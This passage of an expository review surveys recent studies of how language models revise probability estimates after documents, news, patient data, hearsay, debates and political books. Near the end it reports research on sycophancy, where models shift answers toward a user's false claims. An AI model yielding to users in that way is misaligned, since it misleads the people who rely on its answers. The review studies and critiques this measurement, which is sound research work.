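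With one document on each side, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting it came first. This is a small error whichever answer is correct, because the order of the documents should not matter.

Naphade then tested whether a model can identify the document that influenced it most. For 200 questions, Llama named the document whose removal would have the greatest impact, and Naphade removed each document in turn to see which one changed the probability most. The two matched in 26% of cases. Random guessing among nine documents would succeed about 11% of the time, so Llama did better than chance, but its answers were usually wrong. The test is also rather strict. If two documents make the same point, removing either one may change little, and a document that matters less can rank first by a small margin.

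Models can also recognise which source is more reliable without giving it the weight it deserves. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, models that were almost equally good at recognising the more reliable source differed greatly in how they used this knowledge. When the researchers swapped the sources' track records, the effect on a model's choice ranged from negligible to a complete reversal.

Naphade found that asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But rises and falls can again cancel out in the average. The prompt also asked for the reasoning after the model had answered, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

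### When staying put is an error

Most answers stayed the same after the models saw the complete set of documents. GroupQA does not establish how strong the documents are, so we can't tell whether the answers should have changed. If the two sides have equal weight, a model that started at 0.8 should remain there, as in the two-study example. If the "yes" documents are stronger, a model that started at "no" and stayed there may have ignored them. Agreement with the majority of documents ranged from 68% to 73%, but this doesn't show whether the models weighed the evidence correctly, because one good trial can outweigh a majority of weak pages.

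The correct answer also depends on the prompt's wording. One prompt in the paper's appendix instructs the model to assign probabilities "based only on the information provided". Taken literally, this means the model should set its prior aside and answer 0.5 instead of 0.8 after reading perfectly balanced documents. However, the appendix prompt has the model write out its probabilities, whereas the main text describes token probabilities, so it is unclear which of the two answers is the right standard for the reported results.

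A model could also be right to leave its belief unchanged because the web text it was trained on may include the same pages or reports of the same studies. If so, its prior already reflects that evidence, and updating on it again would count it twice. This cannot happen with invented events, but it is hard to rule out for any well-known controversy.

### Doubting the source

In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence, and each side became more convinced of its original view. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, work out when a reader who follows Bayes' theorem could become more convinced in this way because she doubts the source.

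In their model, the reader is told how results are produced but suspects that some other process may be at work. If τ is her trust in the official account, she calculates

probability of a result = τ × its probability under the official account + (1 − τ) × its probability under the suspected process

Suppose that studies of caffeine reach the right conclusion 70% of the time, and a reader who gives a claim about caffeine a probability of 0.8 sees one positive and one negative result. If she fully trusts the reports of both results, the probability of this pair is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 whether the claim is true or false, so she stays at 0.8.

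Now suppose she thinks that one result in five is fabricated by tossing a coin. A positive result then has a probability of 0.66 if the claim is true and 0.34 if it is false. Her doubt weakens both results equally, so the pair has a probability of 0.66 × 0.34 whether or not the claim is true, and she stays at 0.8.

Her answer changes if she suspects that the fabricated results are always negative, perhaps because a rival company pays for them. A positive result now has a probability of 0.56 if the claim is true and 0.24 if it is false. The pair of results has a probability of 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246 if the claim is true and 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.35, which raises her probability from 0.80 to 0.84, because the negative result may be fabricated and so counts for less against the claim.

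A sceptic who starts at 0.2 and has the same suspicion would also move up, to 0.25, becoming less sceptical. She becomes more sceptical, falling to 0.16, only if she suspects that the fabricated results are positive. Noor and Yang's main point about mixed evidence is that doubt alone does not make people read it in favour of what they already believe. Readers on both sides will do so only if what they suspect depends on their prior.

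So a model that becomes more confident after reading balanced documents might be reasoning correctly if it distrusts one side's documents more than the other's. GroupQA gives models little basis for such distrust because Naphade removed the web addresses and publication dates, though a paragraph's content can still reveal its source. The study does not report how often models moved further in their original direction, so it cannot show whether they read mixed evidence this way. To find out, a researcher would need to record the direction and size of each change in confidence, then ask the model how reliable each document is before it learns which side the document supports.

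### One report counted twice

Web documents often repeat one another, and a model has to judge how much evidence each repetition adds. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) replaces the documents with short reports whose correct combined weight a program can calculate. Each report is a statement that a hidden claim is true or false, and is right 65% of the time.

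The starting probability is 0.5, or odds of 1. A report in favour has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and raises the probability to 0.65. If a second page copies that report, the probability should stay at 0.65. A reader who treats the copy as independent multiplies by 1.86 again and reaches 0.78. In a mixed set, the same mistake can produce a verdict when the evidence is balanced. One report in favour and one against should leave the probability at 0.5, but counting the opposing report twice lowers it to 0.35.

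Many real cases fall between a copy and an independent report. If two journalists interview the same witness and their articles agree, the second article makes it less likely that the first journalist misheard, but it can't correct the witness's mistakes. Shao and colleagues vary this dependence from 0, where the reports err independently, to 1, where they always agree. In each puzzle, two sources give three reports each, and the prompt states every number needed for the calculation. The table shows how much weight agreeing reports from one source should carry and how much Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them. A single report has a weight of 1.

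| Dependence | Correct probability after two reports, starting at 0.5 | Correct weight of three reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku gave three fully dependent reports almost the weight of three independent ones. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the prior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact posterior on nearly all 2,976 puzzles. Those two ran with reasoning on and the other two with it off, which may explain much of the difference. When a later version of the prompt told Haiku not to show its reasoning, the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

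Shao and colleagues tried to fix this by telling models to count each source once. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, but with independent reports their root mean square error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points, because the instruction made them discard good evidence. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when dependence was low and better when it was high. Luna's answers improved with independent reports, even though it rarely followed the instruction. A grader that checked only whether models followed the instruction would therefore have given the highest marks to the answers it had damaged most.

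A gentler note warned the models against both overcounting and undercounting, without giving numbers. It did almost no harm to any of the four, but it helped Haiku much less when the reports were fully dependent.

Opus and Sol also needed the numbers to do well. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the figures, Opus matched the full-information posterior on 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol on 435, down from all 998 for both. They were unlikely to match it every time without those figures. Someone reading about caffeine has even less information, since two web pages may rely on the same trial without either one mentioning it.

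## Probabilities revised on news, patient data and single statements

Outside a puzzle, nobody can compute exactly how far a news story or a patient's latest measurements should move a probability. But researchers can check whether a model's probability moved in the right direction, and compare the size of the change with the change people made on the same question. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) makes this comparison with a benchmark called EvolveCast. The questions come from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events and revise them as news arrives.

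### News and human forecasters

Their example question is whether OpenAI will release GPT-6 in 2025. Forecasters start at 55%, read that the company's chief executive has hinted at a major announcement, and move to 70%. A model also starts at 55% and moves in the right direction, but only to 60%, 10 points short. The forecasters' odds rise from 1.22 to 2.33 and the model's from 1.22 to 1.50, so on a logarithmic scale the news shifts the model's odds about a third as much as the forecasters' (0.9 dB against 2.8 dB).

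EvolveCast contains 1,613 pairs of a question and a news article, covering 203 yes/no questions with at least 100 forecasts each. Yuan and colleagues treated each new comment from a forecaster as a sign that something had happened. They searched for articles from the week before the comment and kept the one most similar to it. In a hand check of 20 pairs, 90% of the articles were relevant. The model first gives a probability as of the day the question opened. In a separate prompt, it sees the article's headline and gives a probability as of the day of the article.

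The study scores the two changes in four ways:

| Measure | Value in the GPT-6 example |
|---|---|
| Directional agreement: did both forecasts rise, both fall or both stay still? | Yes, both rose |
| Squared gap between the two updates | (0.05 − 0.15)² = 0.010 |
| The same gap after dividing each update by the average of the forecasts before and after it | (0.087 − 0.240)² = 0.023 |
| Squared distance from the crowd after the news, minus the distance before | 0.010 − 0 = 0.010 |

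The models were three small DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason before answering, and three ordinary models from the same families. The table shows the R1 models' directional agreement when they stated their probabilities.

| Model | One news item | All news items so far | One item plus the crowd's current forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen-1.5B | 25.3% | 25.5% | 27.9% |
| R1 Qwen-7B | 35.3% | 32.4% | 30.8% |
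| R1 LLaMA-8B | 33.6% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

Picking "up", "down" or "still" at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so only one model did noticeably better than guessing. The three ordinary models matched the crowd in 22% to 26% of cases. For all six models, the squared distance from the crowd grew after the news.

The answer format may explain part of this. Models answered with a whole number from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), so they could move only in steps of about ten points and could not have made the move from 55% to 60% in the example. But the scoring counted any change in the crowd's forecast as a rise or a fall. If a story justified a change of three points, a model that sensibly repeated its answer was scored as disagreeing with the crowd.

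When the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged ("still"), LLaMA-8B's agreement rose to nearly 49%. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the headlines contained usable information that the models could not turn into numbers. But the two larger models strongly favoured "still" in this format, so some of the improvement may come from a cautious default rather than a better reading of the news.

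### Did the models update too little?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models update too conservatively but, as Jhang points out, they do not directly compare the size of the models' updates with the crowd's. A squared gap does not show whether a model moved too little or too much. If the crowd moved by 15 points, a model that moved by 5 and one that moved by 25 would both get 0.010.

Their treatment of the crowd's forecasts makes the sizes harder still to interpret. Before scoring, they convert the crowd's probability P with the formula

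reference = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂(2P)))

This leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. The crowd's move from 55% to 70% becomes a move from 53.4% to 61.9%, or 8.5 points. The paper does not mention converting the models' answers in the same way. If they were not converted, a model that copied the crowd exactly would miss the reference update by 6.5 points, while the model that moved only 5 points would miss it by 3.5, so the scoring would favour the conservatism that the study criticises.

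The two updates also cover different evidence. The crowd's change is measured from the question's opening to the article's date, so it can reflect months of earlier stories or an approaching deadline. The model was given one headline from the end of that period. Giving it all the collected headlines in order should have narrowed the difference, but agreement fell for the two larger models and hardly changed for the smallest.

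### Is the crowd a fair standard?

Yuan and colleagues call the crowd's forecast a proxy for rational updating and accept that it is not the truth. They argue that the outcome would be a worse standard, because it does not show what anyone should have believed at the time. If the available news makes an event 60% likely, 60% is the right answer even if the event happens, and scoring by the outcome would favour a model that had blindly said 100%.

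This is true of one question but not of many, because honest probabilities earn the best Brier score on average. EDB-Bio has thousands of hypotheses to average over, but EvolveCast has only 203 questions, so their outcomes would be a very noisy way to grade small updates. Grading against a crowd's forecast is therefore a sensible practical choice if the crowd is good.

The evidence that the crowd is well calibrated is weaker than the paper suggests. Yuan and colleagues describe Metaculus's record as closely aligned with perfect calibration, but roughly half of the observed frequencies lay within a 90% interval around it, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster should land about nine times in ten. A well-calibrated crowd can also be slow to update, because the average includes old forecasts from people who have not returned to the question. A model that reacted correctly and at once would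 then appear to overreact. Comparison with the crowd is useful for showing whether a model updates as these forecasters do, but it does not show which of the two is wrong when they disagree.

### Editing a patient's record

Researchers don't need a human reference if they write the new evidence themselves, because they then know whether it should raise or lower the probability. Zeng and Zhang (2026) took this approach in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of intensive-care patients. The model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours.

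The researchers used 4,545 transitions, each from one point in a patient's record to the next. For each transition, they kept the earlier measurements and the model's earlier estimate fixed and wrote eight versions of what came next. The strong worsening version raised the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, lowered blood-oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and increased extra oxygen by 4 litres a minute. The strong improving version did the opposite, and there were moderate and subtle versions in both directions. The redundant version repeated the earlier measurements, and the neutral one stated that no new measurements were available.

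With these edits, a rule-based grader can check the direction of a change by subtracting one estimate from the other. The estimate should rise after a worsening edit, fall after an improving one and stay the same after the other two. The grader can also check that stronger edits produce larger changes. Neither check requires a doctor to supply the correct probability or a language model to interpret the answer.

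| Edit | Subtle | Moderate | Strong | Moved in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening | +16.4 points | +30.9 points | +45.2 points | 97.3% to 99.9% |
| Improving | −11.7 points | −18.7 points | −25.6 points | 86.8% to 91.9% |

After neutral edits the estimate did not change. After redundant ones it stayed the same in 96.99% of cases, and the average change was only 0.74 points. That average comes entirely from the remaining 3%, so those estimates must have moved by about 25 points each. Most of the time the model recognised old information as old, but when it failed, it failed badly. (The prompt contained the model's earlier estimate, so a model could pass both controls by copying it.)

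These are good results for the direction of the revisions, but they don't show whether 45 points is the right size, and they give little evidence of whether the model can predict who needs a ventilator. On the real, unedited records, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.545, barely above guessing, and a Brier score of 0.281, worse than always answering 0.5.

### Bad news and good news

Zeng and Zhang found that worsening edits moved the model's risk estimates further than improving ones, by 4.8 points for subtle edits, 12.1 for moderate ones and 19.7 for strong ones. Some of this difference could arise because a patient whose risk starts at 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. To adjust for this, they divided each rise by the largest possible rise and each fall by the largest possible fall, then subtracted the second fraction from the first. The asymmetry reversed slightly for subtle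 edits (−0.030) but remained for moderate (0.061) and strong (0.158) edits.

However, dividing by the available room is not quite the right correction. Suppose the risk is 20% and two edits have equal and opposite weights, one multiplying the odds by 4 and the other dividing them by 4. Bayes' theorem gives 50% and about 6%. The rise uses 30 of the 80 points above, and the fall uses 14 of the 20 below. The score is the difference between these two shares, so an even-handed reader gets about −0.33 instead of zero. Starting from 80%, the same reader gets +0.33. Among the patients with the lowest earlier estimates, the model scored +0.324 after strong edits, so it was further from even-handed than that score suggests. Among those with the highest, it scored only +0.067, but it could still be responding more strongly to good news.

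The opposing edits were also not always the same size. An edit can lower an oxygen saturation of 97% by 7 points but raise it by only 3, and it cannot reduce extra oxygen for a patient who receives none. Zeng and Zhang kept their edits within physiological limits, so improving edits were probably weaker for patients who were already fairly well. Those patients presumably tended to have the lowest estimates, where the asymmetry was largest. The model may in fact respond more to bad news, but showing this would require equally strong edits in both directions.

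### When the model sees its earlier answer

Zeng and Zhang, unlike Jhang, show the model its earlier estimate, and they measured how this affects the new one. They kept the patient's current record unchanged and told the model that its earlier estimate had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Changing this figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points on average. The increase was 24.5 points in a second set of patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

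A reader should carry a prior forward when it summarises evidence she can no longer see. Here, the model could still see measurements from the whole stay, because each record summarised the previous 24 hours and the latest came from 24 hours after admission. The model should therefore have given the prior almost no weight.

In the unedited records, showing the model its own real estimate from the previous record increased its error in 46.2% of cases and reduced it in 30.3%, compared with estimates made without it. Average error grew in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated made its estimates less close to that assessment, but also slightly less accurate.

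A rule worked better than a warning. The program counted each of seven measurements, such as oxygen saturation and blood acidity, as a sign that the patient had improved or deteriorated. It kept the earlier estimate's effect only if that effect matched the direction with more signs, and only if the lead was at least two. Otherwise it used the fresh estimate. Of the kept changes that altered accuracy, 46.9% increased the error, compared with 60.4% without the rule. But the program kept the earlier estimate's effect in only 5.6% of cases.

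### Three readings of the same evidence

Whether a model's confidence appears to rise or fall after new evidence can depend on how confidence is measured. Kim and colleagues measured it in three ways on questions from science (SciQ), trivia and school mathematics. They asked the model to state the probability that its answer was right, took the token probability of the answer, and asked the question repeatedly to see how often the most common answer came up. For the third measure, they used GPT-4o to group answers that meant the same thing, because exact matching would have counted synonyms as different answers.

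The table shows how GPT-4o's average confidence on 200 science questions changed, in percentage points, from its level with no passage. As before, a conflicting passage is entirely false, and a mixed one adds false sentences to the correct ones.

| Passage | Stated confidence | Token probability | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +6.1 | +17.8 | +9.6 |
| Mixed | +5.2 | +19.2 | +9.3 |
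| Conflicting | −5.0 | +3.2 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant | −6.4 | −5.6 | −2.0 |

After a conflicting passage, the model became less confident, more confident or no different, depending on how confidence was measured. None of these results is necessarily a mistake, because the model may have switched to the false answer and be rating that one. By all three measures, the mixed passage had almost the same effect as the correct one, and irrelevant text lowered confidence, though on trivia questions the consistency of GPT-4o's repeated answers rose from 84.5% to 94.3% after irrelevant text. Passages from a different field affected the models less than passages on other questions from the same collection.

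Some of the largest effects disappear in averages. Kim and colleagues report no significant effect of conflicting passages on stated confidence, with a p-value of 0.99. The test compares six averages, one for each combination of two models and three collections. Five fell by 2 to 5 points, but the sixth, GPT-3.5 on mathematics, rose by 19 points, which cancels the five falls almost exactly. GPT-3.5's confidence rose while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%, because it followed the false working to a wrong answer.

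The three readings also change differently with the source of a passage. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, stated an average confidence of 98.1% when a passage came from an authoritative source and 82.2% when it came from an anonymous post or a private individual. Its token probabilities were 94.4% and 95.5%, and its repeated answers agreed 97.4% and 98.6% of the time. A researcher who looked only at token probabilities would have concluded that the model ignored the source. Readers would expect the model to state more confidence in authoritative sources, but its accuracy was nearly the same for both kinds of source (86.5% and 85.5%), so the extra confidence was not justified by better answers.

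### Hearsay and fact

Jhang tested how wording changes an update when the statement stays the same. Each item is a short scene with a claim about it. In Jhang's example, the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, so it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The formal test used up to 240 scenes from an existing dataset, each with one statement that strengthens the claim and one that weakens it. It covered 15 combinations of a model and a way of running it.

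When the prompt presented the statement as something learned, all 15 moved in the expected direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. When it began "Someone said that", 13 of them moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less, and the other two showed no reliable difference.

The models discounted hearsay by different proportions for strengthening and weakening statements, though a careful reader might discount both equally. In OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, hearsay cut the average rise after a strengthening statement from 14.4 points to 4.7 but left the fall after a weakening one at about 26. In GPT-6.1 Sol, the rise shrank only from 25.9 to 23.3, while the fall shrank from 24.7 to 16.5. Hearsay also increased the share of updates that moved in the wrong direction, from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2 and from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol.

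Some of these apparent reversals may come from errors in the answer key. An edited measurement should move a probability in a fairly clear direction, but someone has to judge which way a statement should move it. Jhang judged 20 other statements from the dataset without seeing their labels and agreed with 17 of the labels. Of the remaining three statements, two seemed to have no effect and one seemed to point the opposite way from its label.

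### One estimate or five

Jhang also asked for five probability estimates, each with a weight, and took the weighted average to reduce the extreme answers that can hide an update. The table compares this method with asking for a single estimate. Movement is the average change in the expected direction, in points. Extreme answers are at most 5% or at least 95%.

| Model | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates |
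|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 6.3 | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 10.7 | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 15.3 | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 22.8 | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% |

Using five estimates instead of one removed most of the extreme answers in the small models, but also much of their sensitivity to evidence. In OLMo-2, the share of statements that left the estimate unchanged fell from about 29% to almost none. The share that moved it in the expected direction rose only from about 55% to 59%, while the share that moved it in the wrong direction rose from about 16% to 40%. The larger models lost little or no sensitivity.

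Rounding can hide updates, just as extreme starting points can. Earlier work that Jhang cites found that models mostly state their confidence in multiples of five, so a statement that deserves a two-point change may produce none. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated its earlier number after 8% to 9% of statements, and the two small models did so after 16% to 29%. Rounding, extreme starting points or a real lack of response to the statement could each cause a repeat, and the repeated number alone doesn't show which one did.

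The same five estimates can yield different updates, depending on how they are reduced to one. For gpt-oss-120b, the plain average moved 5.9 points less than the single estimate, the weighted average moved 2.3 points less, and the estimate with the highest weight moved 1.7 points more. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the highest-weighted estimate moved most and the plain average least. The weights therefore seem to contain some information about the evidence, except in OLMo-2, whose weights usually did not add up to 1.

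Part of any single update is due to chance. Jhang asked each model the same question twice for a subset of 20 scenes, and the two estimates differed by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B. Averages over 240 scenes can still show how Qwen3-8B responds to evidence, but a single 10-point change could easily have happened without any new evidence.

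## Beliefs before and after debate, persuasion and reading

Geng and colleagues studied how a long argument or a whole book changes a model's stated beliefs on moral and political questions, most of which have no answer key. Such arguments and books are larger pieces of evidence than a single statement or a set of new measurements.

In the debate test, two models that had taken opposite sides each tried to convince the other. In the persuasion test, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind using a single technique: facts, moral values, social norms, empathy or the views of respected people. Each pair of models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had agreed to answer and the other had refused.

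Two further tests had no persuader. In one, a model summarised a political book or speech, capped at 80,000 words. In the other, it searched the web for material about the work and wrote a report. Seven of the works leaned conservative and seven progressive. Before and after each task, the model chose between supporting and opposing statements on 51 political questions, such as gun control and rent control.

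### How far the answers moved

The main score is the share of choices that reversed. For ratings from 0 to 100, Geng and colleagues adjust the change for the side on which the model started:

- If the first rating was below 50, adjusted change = second rating − first rating.
- If the first rating was above 50, adjusted change = first rating − second rating.

A positive number means the model moved away from its original side. A model that goes from 80 to 55 scores +25, and one that goes from 20 to 10 scores −10 because it moved further towards its original side. Without the adjustment, a move from 80 to 55 and a move from 20 to 45 would average to zero, although both models moved 25 points towards the other side.

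The table shows the percentage of statements and actions that reversed. The persuasion column is for persuasion with facts.

| Model | Debate: statements / actions | Persuasion: statements / actions | Reading: statements / actions | Web research: statements / actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
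| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not run | not run | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not run | not run | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed its statements most under persuasion. The most effective technique depended on the measure. Facts reversed more of its choices than appeals to values did (72.7% against 60.8%), but appeals to values moved its ratings further (35.6 points against 29.4).

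The effect of reading varied greatly by work. Grok 4 reversed 51.0% of its choices after reading *Mandate for Leadership*, the policy book of Project 2025, but 13.7% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Conservative works generally had larger effects. Geng and colleagues point out that the models initially leaned progressive, which left more room to move the other way. GPT-5, for example, first took the conservative side on only 21.6% of the questions.

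All these models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on later ones. By contrast, *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports that models in multi-turn political roleplay often hedged but rarely changed sides. The two studies' setups differ too much for this to count as a failed replication.

### Statements and actions

To measure actions, Geng and colleagues either asked a model what it would do in a situation or gave it simulated tools and a task. GPT-5-mini then labelled the position that each action reflected. In one scenario, a model working at a border checkpoint refused entry to an applicant with missing documents, and GPT-5-mini labelled this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who favours open immigration might also enforce the existing paperwork rules, so the refusal is better evidence of how the model does the job than of its politics.

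In debates, GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. Geng and colleagues interpret such differences as a partial mismatch between beliefs and behaviour. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements, since the percentages for individual works correspond to 51 questions for statements but only 39 for actions. Some averages of these percentages also differ from the figures in the main table. Grok 4's action results average 32.5% across the 14 works, but the table gives 23.3%. The higher figure would mean that reading changed its actions more than its statements. GPT-5's statement results average 10.4%, but the table gives 13.5%.

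Another possible explanation is that the changes in actions reflect background rates, produced by models that act inconsistently or by a grader that labels similar actions differently. GPT-5 changed far more statements after reading than after web research, but almost the same share of actions (10.1% and 9.9%). Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 also changed nearly as many actions after research as after reading. If GPT-5-mini, the grader, mislabelled a random 5% of actions, 9.5% of unchanged positions would appear to have changed.

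Grok 4's actions varied with the books it read. They reversed in 59% to 70% of cases after four of the conservative works, but in no more than 23.1% after any of the progressive ones. Random labelling errors would not produce such a difference.

### Asking again with nothing in between

A researcher could find the background rate of changed answers by asking each question twice with no debate or reading in between. Geng and colleagues report no such control. They test whether the share of changed answers is greater than zero. Because a share cannot be negative, a model that sometimes answers at random would pass this test without reading anything.

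The adjusted rating has the same weakness. Suppose a model has no settled view and answers 40 or 60 with equal probability each time. Whether its first answer is 40 or 60, its second averages 50, which counts as a move of 10 points away from its original side. The model appears to have been persuaded by 10 points on average, although nothing has influenced it.

Jhang repeated questions about everyday scenes and found that random variation in the answers can be substantial. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) built opposing political assumptions into the wording of questions, which shifted the answers of all seven models in its main analysis. Answers that depend this much on wording may also change because of an irrelevant remark earlier in the conversation.

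The reversal rate after web research gives a rough idea of the background rate, though research is not a proper control because the material could influence the model. GPT-5 reversed only 1.7% of its political choices after research, and none for five of the 14 works. Its answers were evidently quite repeatable, so the book must explain most of the 31.4% that reversed after it read *Mandate for Leadership*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed only two to four percentage points more of their choices after reading than after research, so most of their changes after reading could have had some other cause.

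The debates have no comparable condition. If a model answers independently each time with fixed probabilities, two of its answers to a yes/no question differ at most half the time. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5's 72.7%, unless the researchers chose questions in a way that favoured answers it rarely gives. Random variation could explain much more of a rate near 24%, because two answers from a model that gives its usual answer 86% of the time would differ about that often.

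### Whether the arguments deserved it

Even a real change may not be a mistake. Geng and colleagues describe their results as a threat to the reliability of models, but they measure how far answers moved, not how good the arguments were. When two debaters start on opposite sides, they can agree only if one changes position. A model that never changed its answers would look stable in this test even if it ignored good arguments.

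According to Geng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 often refused requests and was then more likely to persuade the other model that they were harmful. If the other model had overlooked a real danger, changing its answer was an improvement, but the score counts that change the same as giving in to a bad argument.

Reading political texts is a weaker justification for large changes in belief. A reader who knows that a book presents one side should allow for the arguments it leaves out, as she would when weighing the balanced documents in GroupQA. The models' training data also probably included *Capital* and *The Prince*, or discussions of them. The reading prompt asked for a summary that captured the spirit of the text, and some models may have kept writing in that spirit when they answered the political questions.

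Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the books' arguments from that of their general tone. For each of ten political topics, they found the sentences closest in meaning to the topic, then either removed those sentences or showed the model only those sentences. Given three complete conservative works, Grok 4 reversed 90.0% of its choices on these topics. Removing the 200 most relevant sentences for each topic left that figure unchanged. They conclude that the text's broader framing, rather than specific information about the topic, causes the change.

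If so, much of the change would be hard to justify, because a text with no argument about rent control gives little reason to reverse a position on it. But the ten most relevant sentences alone reversed 76.7% of the choices (23 of 30, across three works and ten topics), compared with 27 of 30 for the full text. The relevant sentences were enough to produce most of the effect but were not necessary for it. The rest of each book may have contained other relevant arguments, including general ones about the role of government. An equally long text with no political content would have been a useful comparison.

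### Giving in to a user

A persuader may influence a model with evidence or with social pressure. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with a user, is hard to measure because the user's opinion can also be evidence. A user who says an answer is wrong may have information the model lacks, so shifting somewhat towards her view may be reasonable.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model for the probability of an outcome in three versions of a prompt. The first gives no opinion, the second says that a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and the third says "I believe" it will. The change from the first version to the second measures the effect of hearing an opinion at all. With the second version as a control, the further change in the third measures the effect of the opinion being the user's. The questions concern how a conversation will end, whether an action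 is moral and whether it is socially acceptable in a particular country.

For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the third person's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.323 on average, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.075. If the logarithms are natural, a probability of 50% would rise to about 58% with the third person's opinion and about 60% with the user's. Without the control, the whole ten-point rise would have seemed to come from the opinion being the user's. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, showed the opposite pattern. The third person's opinion had almost no effect, but the user's would have raised a probability of 50% to about 76%.

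The comparison assumes that the user and the third person are equally well informed. This is reasonable when the user asks about a stranger's conversation, but a user who asks about her own dispute may know more than anyone else mentioned in the prompt, which would justify some of the extra movement.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each model how likely the evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not, then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior implied by these answers. Pressure from a user sometimes brought the model's stated posterior closer to this figure. When GPT-4o-mini had already updated too much and then moved further towards the user, its root mean square error rose by 0.097. When it had updated too little, the same pressure reduced the error by 0.104. Across all cases the error hardly changed (−0.012), so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy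 could have missed the sycophancy. However, the calculated posterior leaves out the user's opinion, so it cannot be used to judge how much weight a well-informed user's opinion deserves.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar comparison on newer models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party or a credible source such as an expert. The four models, two from the GPT-5.6 family and two from Claude 5, followed the credible source most often, then the user, then the neutral third party. When the user and the credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the credible source's.

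Another control tested whether the models were trying to please the user. The models were told either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both cases. This makes it less likely that the models were deliberately seeking approval, although a habit of agreeing, learned from human ratings in training, could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

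Shapira and colleagues also included questions that the models had first answered wrongly, with the user or a credible source now suggesting the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from the credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. The odds of adopting a suggestion were about 1.4 times as high for the credible source as for the user with Opus 5, and about 14 times as high with Sonnet 5. A test of sycophancy alone would clearly favour Opus 5 because it was harder to sway, but Opus 5 distinguished less between good and poor sources.

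Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. In two small open models, setting 1,000 parameters to zero reduced agreement with users but also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources. General performance barely changed. A test of belief revision should therefore include credible corrections as well as unsupported challenges.

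Tracking what a user believes without adopting the belief is a separate ability. *BeliefShift* tests it over 10 to 50 simulated sessions in which a user's views on health, politics, values or products may change. The answer key consists of human judgments of what the user believes after each session. Models that adapted strongly to the user tended to drift toward her views, while those that kept to the facts missed some of her genuine changes of mind.

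### The same number from a user and a calculator

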